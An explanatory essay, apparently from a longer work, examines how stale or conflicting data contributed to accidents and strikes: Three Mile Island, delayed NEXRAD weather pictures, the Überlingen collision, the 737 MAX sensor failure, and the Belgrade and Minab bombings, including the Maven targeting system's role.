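Both gauges were right, so this was not strictly a conflict between sources. The plant had no instrument that measured how much water covered the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser. That inference holds as long as the rest of the system is full of liquid. With a hole at the top of the pressuriser, the pressure dropped until water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose while the total amount of water in the system fell. The mistake was to assume that the rest of the system was still full of liquid.

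The operators trusted the pressuriser's water-level reading. They had been trained not to fill the pressuriser completely, because the steam at the top cushions changes in pressure. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing in water. Within minutes the operators turned one off and cut back the flow from the other. This would have been sensible if the reactor had too much water, but it was losing water, and the decision was disastrous. Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, had also reduced the emergency water after a relief valve stuck open in September 1977. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, but the lesson did not reach the crew in Pennsylvania.

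Several other readings indicated that the valve was open. Steam from it passed down a pipe into a drain tank, where pressure rose until a safety disc burst about 15 minutes into the accident. Water then collected in the basement of the reactor building. The tank's gauges were on the back of the control panel, out of the operators' sight. Temperatures recorded at the drain pipe reached 285°F. Under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F there was a sign of an open valve.

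The operators had seen the pipe temperature and had an explanation for it. A valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe often ran at close to 200°F while the plant operated. The relief valve had also just opened, as it was meant to, and a pipe that has carried steam stays hot for a while. In the first few minutes, a high reading was nearly as likely with the valve closed as with it open. An hour later, the pipe should have cooled if the valve had closed, so the same reading was strong evidence that it was open. Like Petrov's empty radar screen, the reading became stronger evidence as time passed, but the operators had already attributed it to the leak and the earlier release of steam.

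More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no way to suppress the minor ones. A printer recorded the alarms in order, but the commission found that it fell more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed. That delay was longer than the valve had been open, so the newest printout could describe a much earlier stage of the accident.

The leak ended at 6:22, when operators closed a second valve on the same line, called a block valve. They could have done this at any time, without first deciding whether to trust the lamp. Closing the block valve was also a good test, because it was easy to reverse and a recovery in pressure would have shown where the water was going.

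The lamp therefore does not fully explain the accident. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, calls the operators' ignorance of the open valve "a contributing factor" and notes that the instruments did not clearly indicate its position. The commission also gave great weight to training and procedures. A better lamp would have corrected only one of the operators' wrong beliefs, but that belief may have made the others plausible.

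### Measuring the valve itself

After the accident, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, required operating plants and applicants for operating licences to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. Its detailed guidance accepted either a reliable detector of the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. The second option measures what operators care about, whether anything is escaping, rather than the position of the valve. EPRI tested one way to detect flow, using microphone-like sensors attached to the outside of the valve or pipe. Steam rushing through an open valve is far louder than the background noise around a closed one.

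A valve panel should show the command and the measured position separately and alert operators when they differ. The most important message it can give is that a valve was commanded to close but is still open, and a single lamp cannot show this. The alarm has to allow the valve a few seconds to move, or it will sound at every normal operation and operators will learn to ignore it.

Each sensor is one more device that can fail in a place people can't easily enter. The Supply System, a utility in Washington State, warned that radiation and repeated heating could alter the behaviour of its position indicators over time, so the design had to let staff check, test and calibrate them. The US Department of Energy's guidance on independent checks, DOE (1993), says that a fault in the sensor, the transmission or the display can make a position light wrong, and that some such faults have gone unnoticed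 for a long time. It tells staff to check at the equipment itself unless radiation or another hazard prevents it, as often happens during an accident.

A plant also needs a rule for when the measurement is lost. One set of operating limits in the NRC's files lets a reactor keep running without the pressure switches that show valve position, provided operators can work out the position from the discharge temperature and from readings in the pool that receives the steam. The crew at Three Mile Island explained away this kind of reading, but these limits name it as a substitute that someone has a duty to watch. *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), from the BWR Owners' Group, an association of companies with boiling-water reactors, reviewed the benefits of the separate indicators and asked the regulator to relax the requirement for them. These reactors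 differ from the one at Three Mile Island, and an indicator that repeats what other instruments show may add little. However, the crew at Three Mile Island also had other instruments that indicated the valve's position, and they did not put the readings together.

### The age of a radar picture

The weather picture in a small aircraft is usually based on sound measurements, but the pilot can easily misjudge how old they are. In the United States, companies and public agencies combine scans from about 160 ground radars, a network called NEXRAD, into one picture, or *mosaic*. Aircraft receive it either by satellite subscription or from a free ground broadcast called FIS-B. The cockpit display shows the picture's age beside it, such as "1 min".

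In June 2012 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, issued a safety alert about the age displayed with weather radar mosaics. That age is the time since the mosaic was created, not since the radar observed the rain (NTSB, 2012). In extreme cases, the oldest radar data in the picture can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age, though the board did not consider this typical.

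The alert drew on two fatal accidents. In one, a Piper carrying a pilot and four passengers broke up in heavy rain near Bryan, Texas, on the evening of 19 December 2011. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how the board's meteorologist reconstructed the timing of the satellite picture by comparing it with the archive of the nearest radar. The table applies the reconstructed intervals to the four times that matter for any display. The last row adds a hypothetical four-minute wait before the pilot looks.

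| Time | What happens | True data age | Age on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The radar begins the matching scan of the rain | 0 | No picture yet |
| Processed | The provider's mosaic gets its time | 7 min 18 s | 0 |
| Received | The picture reaches the aircraft | 8 min 22 s | About 1 min |
| Displayed | The pilot looks at it, four minutes later | 12 min 22 s | About 5 min |

The display counts from the wrong starting time, so the age it shows stays wrong by just over seven minutes. The server timestamp in the pump example had much the same defect, but those communications came from a single device. A mosaic combines scans from many radars, and a new mosaic does not necessarily include a new scan from each one. The rain data on one side of the picture may therefore be several minutes older than the data on the other, even though the display shows a single age.

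The times in the Bryan report are slightly inconsistent. It says the aircraft's screen showed the 21:45 picture at 21:44, when radar contact ended, and its analysis describes the displayed weather as only "a couple of minutes" old. An account of the board's findings by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) avoids this inconsistency. It reports that the last three pictures should each have shown an age of one minute, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The displayed age was therefore several minutes too low, whichever picture the pilot was looking at.

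### Ten miles in fifteen minutes

A storm moving at 40 knots (nautical miles per hour) travels 10 nautical miles in 15 minutes. The aircraft's position on the screen comes from GPS and is practically current. The display therefore shows the aircraft where it is now and the storm where it was earlier, so the distance between them on the screen combines positions from two different times.

Suppose the screen shows a storm 12 miles ahead, moving straight towards the aircraft at 40 knots, and gives the data's age as one minute. A careful pilot allows for that minute and puts the storm a little over 11 miles away. If the data is really 16 minutes old, the storm has moved almost 11 miles and is just over one mile away. An aircraft flying at 120 knots would reach it in half a minute, not the four minutes or more the pilot expected. If the storm were moving away, the same error would make it look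 closer than it was, which is much less dangerous. Gaps between storms move too, so a pilot who steers for a gap on the screen may arrive where one of the storms now is.

Smaller errors can matter too. In the other accident in the alert, a medical helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, on 25 March 2010, killing the pilot and two nurses. The radar picture was labelled one minute old but was about five minutes old. It showed a storm seven miles from the helicopter's base when the storm was already crossing the base. To cover that distance in five minutes, the storm would have had to travel at 84 miles an hour, faster than most storms, so new rain had probably also formed ahead of the old. Moving the old picture forward at the storm's speed would not show that new rain. Hughes (2018), a writer for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that a new thunderstorm can become deadly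 in five or ten minutes.

The board found that the probable cause of the Brownsville crash was the pilot's decision to fly into approaching bad weather, and it did not blame the display (Aviation Safety Network, *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 73596*, 2010). He was trying to get ahead of the storm after a night on duty, and investigators could not determine whether fatigue had affected his judgement. An error in the stated age of radar data matters most to a pilot trying to outrun a storm, because a few minutes can decide whether the plan works.

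At Bryan, the board named the pilot's reliance on outdated weather information as a contributing cause. But according to its report, the radar picture would have shown the line of rain only one mile from his path. The manual for his display restricted the picture to "long-range planning purposes only", and AOPA advises pilots to stay 20 nautical miles away from storms. The storms near Bryan were moving at 45 knots, so an error of 8 minutes and 22 seconds amounted to about 6 miles, less than a third of the margin AOPA advises. With a margin of one mile, even a two-minute error would have been too large.

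### Pilots who already knew

Some aviation writers thought the alert contained nothing new for pilots. The board had said it could not find guidance detailing the possible gap between the displayed age and the real conditions. Air Facts Journal called that claim an insult to the people who inform and educate pilots, and pointed to material from 2003. Aviation Week also thinks it unlikely that any current pilot is unaware of the delay, which the FAA's handbooks now cover. But its writer found 13 accidents in the board's database where NEXRAD featured in the analysis, eight of them losses of control in flight. That count is a poor measure of how dangerous the pictures are overall, because no database records the storms that pilots used them to avoid.

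A pilot who knows that radar pictures arrive late still can't tell how old a particular one is, because the same "1 min" can appear over data that is 5 or 16 minutes old. Hua, Ling and Thomas (2015), in *Effects of Delayed Radar Information on Distance Estimation*, cite earlier research suggesting that pilots may not be fully aware of the delay and that it can impair their decisions. Their experiment varied the length of the delay, the speed of the storm and the type of display, all of which could affect how well someone judges the distance to the storm. Even if the label showed the data's true age, the pilot would still have to work out how far the storm had moved since then, possibly while flying through turbulence.

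Experience may not help much either. General Aviation News (2026) describes a flight by a 71-year-old instructor with 30,000 hours. When a controller asked whether he had weather radar on board, he said yes, but he was looking at NEXRAD pictures delivered by satellite. He may only have been speaking loosely, but his answer misstated where the pictures came from. A controller who hears "yes" could reasonably assume that the pilot has a live view of the storm and can choose his own way around it.

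### What a truer age would cost

A radar display should count the picture's age from the time of observation, using the oldest scan that matters for the decision. This requires no new radar, because the scan times already exist. The board's meteorologist could find the start of the Bryan scan to the second. Each program between the radar and the cockpit would have to pass the times on, which takes some data capacity and a lot of agreement among the organisations that run those programs.

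The most useful figure for a weather radar display seems to be the age of the data along the next 50 miles of the flight, though the display would have to recalculate it as the aircraft moved. The age of the oldest scan anywhere in the country would look alarming on most days, and pilots would soon discount it. An average would hide a single late radar that covers the route. If a provider can't supply scan times, the display could say "may be up to 20 minutes older than shown", which is clumsy but better than an exact number with the wrong meaning. A similar warning on a building's file might have to give the possible delay in years.

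A radar on the aircraft measures the storm directly and shows the rain ahead within seconds, but it is expensive, needs room for an antenna, and can miss a storm hidden behind heavy rain. A less expensive option is to ask someone who has more recent weather information. The Bryan pilot was talking to a controller throughout, but he was already in heavy weather at 21:42, when the controller told him he was heading into it and suggested a turn. Help might also come from the ground before take-off. AeroSafety World (2012) notes that the NTSB had asked the FAA in 2006 to require formal dispatch procedures for medical flights, including up-to-date weather information and help in assessing the risk.

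Neither a label nor a dispatcher can supply an observation that nobody has made. In a later accident, the NTSB concluded that an aircraft had probably flown into a shower as it was forming, and that neither delivery service could easily have shown it in time. The screen showed only very light rain near the spot. Displaying the picture's true age would have let the pilot see how many minutes of new weather it left out, though the shower would still have been missing from the screen.

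## Collisions and crashes in aviation: when two sources disagree in the cockpit

Pilots can have current, accurate information and still face a conflict. Over southern Germany in 2002, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their aircraft's collision-avoidance computer issued an instruction to climb. On a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, two sensors measuring the same thing gave different readings, and the flight software acted on the faulty one. The remedies were opposite, in that pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance computer even when it contradicts the controller, while the MAX's software must check that its two sensors agree before it acts.

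### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying north from Italy to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed near Überlingen on Lake Constance. They collided, and everyone on both planes died.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes how little information the controller in Zurich had. The second controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller worked at two screens, and a delayed Airbus on another frequency took most of his attention. Technicians were altering the radar system, and their work had disabled its visual warning of converging aircraft, but nothing on the screen showed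 this. A controller in Karlsruhe got such a warning two minutes before the collision. He and his colleagues tried eleven times to telephone Zurich and could not get through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works without any equipment on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and their replies include their altitude. It uses the delay and direction of each reply to locate the other aircraft, and every second it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. At high altitude it calls out "traffic" about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend.

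| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS calls out traffic | TCAS calls out traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS says climb; the crew has just begun to descend | TCAS says descend; the captain starts down within two seconds |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS says to descend faster |
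| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS says to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The report's appendices, which open with BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include what the pilots said. The Tupolev's copilot, who sat behind the others and had no duties on this flight, told them that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain, an instructor, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller's second call, seven seconds after the advisory, ended the discussion.

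The controller never learned of the TCAS advisory. TCAS did not display advisories on his screen, so he relied on the pilots to report them. The Boeing's crew did so after 23 seconds, once the frequency was free, but he missed the message because the Airbus was calling at the same time. His radar picture, updated every 12 seconds, was also slightly out of date. When he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, it had already descended about 400 feet, and the radar did not clearly show its descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also told the crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left, and the captain seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

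### Two solutions that worked separately

The TCAS computers in two aircraft coordinate, so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend. The system also avoids making aircraft cross each other's altitude. The Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower, so its crew got the instruction to descend.

The controller and TCAS both detected the danger, and each gave instructions that could have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. In a statement that BFU printed with the report, Switzerland said simulation had shown that the first two TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The right-hand column below is a rough estimate from the recorded flight paths.

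| | Boeing descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs | Safe separation | Several hundred feet apart |
| Tupolev descends | Collision | About 1,100 feet apart |

Strictly, the captain faced conflicting instructions rather than conflicting evidence. "Climb" and "descend" cannot be true or false, so he could not have settled the matter by asking which source was more accurate. He needed to know what the Boeing was about to do, and BFU thinks he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction. His display showed whether the other aircraft was climbing or descending, but the Boeing took about ten seconds to build up a real descent, and he had already decided by then.

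The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its instructions if the first ones were failing, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft had swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals because these would have made pilots lose trust in the system. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended at similar rates and never met the conditions. The Boeing's crew instead received a TCAS instruction to descend faster, and they narrowed the gap between the aircraft by following it.

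### Why pilots must now obey the computer

A resolution advisory is an automated recommendation, and the pilot who receives it is the approver. In 2002 contradictory rules left the pilot with a choice he had no time to make. Under training objectives that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, circulated in 1997, pilots were to follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But BFU found that another ICAO document let pilots use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict. The TCAS maker's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that it mattered only when no controller was available. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS as a protection, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The investigators listed these contradictions among the systemic causes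 of the accident.

ICAO's amended text tells pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. ICAO adopted a related requirement for airlines' procedures and training in March 2003, and it applied from that November. The European rule in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* gives the advisory priority over only the vertical part of a controller's instruction, so a pilot can still turn as instructed.

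The rule to follow TCAS works mainly because both crews follow it. Suppose instead that each crew weighs the sources independently and does the opposite of what TCAS advises one time in ten. They would then both climb or both descend in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), almost twice the rate at which each crew departs from the advisory. Even if each crew followed TCAS 99 times in 100, this would happen in about 2% of encounters.

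The crews at Überlingen also had little to gain by weighing the evidence. They were closing at about 710 knots in the dark and could not judge each other's height by eye until the last few seconds. TCAS recalculated every second, while the controller's radar picture could be 12 seconds old. A TCAS manoeuvre is gentle, so following a false advisory usually does little harm, but the pilot has to start it within about five seconds.

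In its statement in the appendices, Russia argues for more weighing of the conflicting evidence, at least by the Boeing's crew. According to Russia, the Boeing's pilots had "a real possibility to avoid collision" because they were on the same frequency and heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. That would have been hard for the Boeing's captain, who was flying alone because his copilot had just left his seat. His own advisory sounded during the last second of the controller's first call. Even if he had worked out the problem and climbed, the Tupolev's captain might have changed his mind and climbed at the same moment, and the two aircraft would again have been moving in the same direction.

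Russia also said the Tupolev's crew could not have followed the TCAS advisory to climb, because they were at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. But that was the situation about 17 seconds after the advisory. When TCAS first issued it, they had barely left 36,000 feet.

If the rule is always to follow one source, pilots will also act on that source's errors. TCAS relies on the altitudes that aircraft report, so a wrong altitude from either aircraft can produce a wrong instruction. It also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. ICAO ranks warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground above TCAS, and lets pilots refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. TCAS takes priority over the controller only in the last half minute or so before a possible collision. Until then the controller keeps the aircraft apart, and BFU objects to pilots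 using the TCAS display to form their own picture of the traffic.

Pilots also have to practise obeying the rule. The Tupolev's crew had never trained with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises did not include a controller giving the opposite instruction.

The investigators also recommended sending TCAS advisories to the controller's screen automatically. If the radar had delivered the advisory with its regular 12-second update, the controller would have received it about three seconds before he repeated his instruction to descend. That might have been enough time to stop him from repeating it, but hardly enough to work out a new solution. The information would have been most useful combined with the rule that crews must obey TCAS, because the controller would then only have needed to stop giving instructions.

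### One sensor out of two on the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar failure.

The 737 has a small vane on each side of the nose to measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too large. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, found that MCAS, which Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, got its data from a single faulty sensor. A false reading from one vane was enough for MCAS to push the nose down, whatever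 the other vane measured.

In effect, the software had a priority rule that always used one vane and ignored the other, but this rule had none of the advantages of the TCAS rule. Ignoring the second vane did not help coordination, because no other crew needed to predict what MCAS would do. It also saved almost no time, since a computer can compare two numbers almost instantly. And while a TCAS manoeuvre is small and familiar to the crew, MCAS could activate repeatedly, and the pilots had not heard of it.

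Boeing had meant the MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. On many aircraft the alert could not appear, because the display software enabled it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. No alert could therefore mean either that the vanes agreed or that the aircraft could not report a disagreement. The controller in Zurich had the same problem when he received no collision warning.

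### Would the alert have helped?

One objection is that the alert would have shown the crew only that two measurements differed, not which was wrong or what to do. The crew would also have had to notice it among other warnings. A vane that reads far too high can set off a false stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column. The 737's computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings can differ from the copilot's, setting off further alerts for each. The vane causes all these symptoms, and an alert about it might have helped the crew connect them. But the most urgent problem was that the nose kept going down, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to link that to a vane.

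The alert might have been more useful to mechanics on the ground. According to KNKT, the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics had installed the faulty sensor. The crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next flight. Mechanics have hours to test each sensor separately, so they don't need an alert that identifies the failed one. A message naming the angle-of-attack sensors would have directed them to the right part if the crew had logged it.

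An alert would be more useful if it described the consequence, for example "angle-of-attack sensors disagree: automatic nose-down trim may be wrong", and referred to a procedure for switching the trim off. Software that can detect the disagreement can also act on it without waiting for the pilot, which is the solution Boeing chose in 2019. MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false angle, and would never push the nose down further than a pilot could counter with the control column. The last two limits matter because both sensors can be wrong and still agree.

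### Two sensors or three

If one vane reads 5 degrees and the other 25, at least one is wrong, but a pilot can't tell which from the 20-degree difference. Without other evidence, each has a 50% chance of being the faulty one, which is as uninformative as the 50% from two equally reliable sources in the missile example.

A third measurement can break the tie, even without a third vane. In steady flight through calm air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of climb. If the nose points up 8 degrees and the aircraft is climbing at 3 degrees, the angle of attack is about 5 degrees, and the vane that reads 25 degrees is wrong. Calculating the angle of climb requires a speed. Because a faulty vane can distort the airspeed on its own side, the calculation has to use the other side's airspeed or a speed from GPS.

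With three vanes, a computer can take the middle reading and ignore an outlier. Suppose each vane fails independently on one flight in 1,000 (an invented figure).

- Software that uses a single vane acts on a false angle on 1,000 flights in a million.
- Software that requires two vanes to agree switches itself off on about 2,000 flights in a million, but acts on a false angle on at most one.
- Software that takes the middle of three readings keeps working when one vane fails, and goes wrong on at most about three flights in a million.

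These figures depend heavily on the vanes failing independently. If ice jams two of the three vanes at the same angle, the vote rejects the only vane that is working. If that happens on one flight in 100,000, it adds ten bad flights in a million, over three times as many as the independent failures cause.

The right way to handle a disagreement between sources depends mostly on what happens if the system does nothing. A function can be switched off if the aircraft can do without it until landing, as Boeing decided was true of MCAS. A function that has to keep working needs a vote among sensors that are unlikely to fail together. Showing the disagreement to a person makes sense if that person has time and some other way to check, as a mechanic does. A crew 36 seconds from a collision has neither, so a priority rule suits TCAS.

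### Washington, January 2025

None of these treatments helps if nothing in the cockpit reveals an error. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Brotak (2026), in *Fatal Discrepancy*, reports the NTSB's finding that the helicopter's barometric altimeter showed 200 feet, the approved height for that part of its route, when the aircraft was nearly 100 feet higher. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, attributes the difference to allowable instrument tolerances, so a routine test might not have found a fault. A second barometric altimeter with the same error would have agreed with the first. A radar altimeter would have been a better check because it times radio waves reflected off the ground and so has different sources of error.

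The altimeter was only one factor. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) emphasizes airspace design and failures of oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists limitations in both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems among the contributing factors. TCAS systems in general stop telling pilots to climb or descend when the aircraft is near the ground. On the Tupolev the cut-off was 900 feet in a descent, about three times the height at which the helicopter was flying.

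## The strikes on Minab in 2026 and Belgrade in 1999: old records that passed every review

Military planners choose many of their targets from records, which may describe a building as it was years ago. Several people normally review a target before anyone approves a strike, but if they all consult the same record, they can all repeat its mistake. This happened in 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and apparently again in 2026, when American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab.

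### An address in New Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, the CIA proposed a strike on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. It was the only target the agency picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). On the night of 7 May, a B-2 bomber hit the building the CIA had identified as the headquarters. It was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the actual headquarters.

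As CIA director, Tenet explained the error to a House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The agency had the headquarters' street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none showed the headquarters or the embassy in its 1999 location. The officer then estimated the position using "intersection" and "resection", methods soldiers learn for locating distant points from known ones. Tenet said these methods give only an approximate location and should not be used to aim bombs.

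The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file then went to US European Command and the Joint Staff. Nothing in it showed that the location was assumed rather than verified, and reviewers there accepted the location as accurate.

The reviewers' check of the coordinates was circular because they compared the target sheet with a database entry that a mapping analyst had made for the same target. This could catch a typing error, but not a wrong building.

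They also searched for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave its old location, some four miles away. Nobody had entered the move in any of them, so their agreement was no better as evidence than the copied missile reports. Tenet explained that analysts built these databases to catalogue targets and paid little attention to buildings that nobody intended to bomb. The search for protected buildings therefore relied on the records that analysts maintained least carefully.

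American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 report on another subject gave its address. Some CIA employees also knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building, but this was weak evidence that it was not an embassy, because such markings may be hard to see from above.

### The officer who doubted the location

Another intelligence officer, who had no part in the targeting, nearly exposed the mistake. He heard of the proposal by chance and remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he phoned the task force officer in Naples responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. He did not yet know that the building was on the list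 of targets.

He found out on the afternoon of 7 May that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to, and another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. Recollections of this call differ. People in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. He was questioning what the building was, and they seem to have concluded that it was worth bombing anyway, though they couldn't know that until his question was answered.

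Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that these calls had no bearing on what was wrong with the targeting process. Even if the officer had stopped the bombing, he said, that would not have shown that the system worked. He was right, but the organisation could have made better use of the lucky discovery. If a reported discrepancy had automatically put the target on hold, the hold would have begun on 4 May and left three days to find the right building.

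In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre (1999) told the committee that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had said how the analyst found it. He suggested that future folders include the method, with higher standards for office buildings in cities than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise in a picture. His claim about the senior officers is hard to test. He also said approvers normally assumed the location was right, so a note about the method might have gone unread unless someone had the job of judging it.

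Hamre said the embassy was the only one of 900 targets that planners had misidentified during target development, and he put the system's success rate at 99.9%. The true rate may have been lower, because bombing the wrong warehouse, unlike bombing an embassy, might go unnoticed. Even at Hamre's rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about one such mistake. NATO took 78 days to hit its 900 targets, while US forces hit more than 1,000 in a single day in 2026.

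### From base to school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school and its grounds in Minab. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's internal investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. It relies on officials who were directly involved in the investigation and asked not to be named.

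Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 and has worked to identify the victims by name. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites at least 175 deaths, a figure Iranian authorities gave the New York Times.

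The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base form a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg reports that the separating walls and entrances were completed in 2017, and describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. American records still classified the site as a Guard facility.

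One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that had no link to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an earlier investigation, which found that the building went through several reviews without anyone updating that database. A letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets". If the reviewers only reread the record, they did not verify what the building was in 2026.

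The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Tenet told Congress in 1999 that this kind of upkeep had a low priority, that managers often cut it first, and that staff found it unrewarding. He also promised that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would help speed up critical updates. Human Rights Watch cites a report that the outdated data behind the Minab coordinates came from the DIA.

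It is not clear what the reviewers could see of the site. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that the officials who prepared the target had worked from seven-year-old satellite images that showed no school. But an image seven years old in February 2026 would date from early 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. Perhaps the officials prepared the target some years before the war, using an image that was already old. The image may have been poor, or they may not have recognised the school in it.

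The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. A newer image would correct an old one, but it may not help a reviewer who already believes the site is a base. The 2018 image showed rows painted for school assemblies, which that reviewer could take for a parade ground. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who say officials missed "subtle changes" in the imagery. Officials told Bloomberg that the evidence of a new use was clear. Both descriptions could be honest, since a playground is much easier to see when you know it is there.

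### What Maven combines and shows

US Central Command, which carried out the strike, planned its targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based display that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Staff previously had to move this information between eight or nine systems. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

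Image-recognition models search the satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a target, Maven lists the weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface.

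Maven can also draw up the list of targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says commanders can generate lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list of priorities, according to Bloomberg, and the school site, labelled as a Guard facility when it went into Maven, became a recommended target for the first day. The software could have made every calculation correctly and still ranked the school as a naval facility, because it relies on the label in each record.

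Accounts differ on how much the language model contributed. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither account shows that a language model proposed the school as a target.

The number of data sources measures how much information Maven takes in overall, not how many sources have observed a particular building. A planner could have 179 sources on the region and only one old record of what a building is for. CSIS says the map combines "all available sources", but the analyst's 2019 note may not have been available to it. None of these accounts describes the approvers' screens, so it isn't known whether the screens showed the record's age, the latest image or the note.

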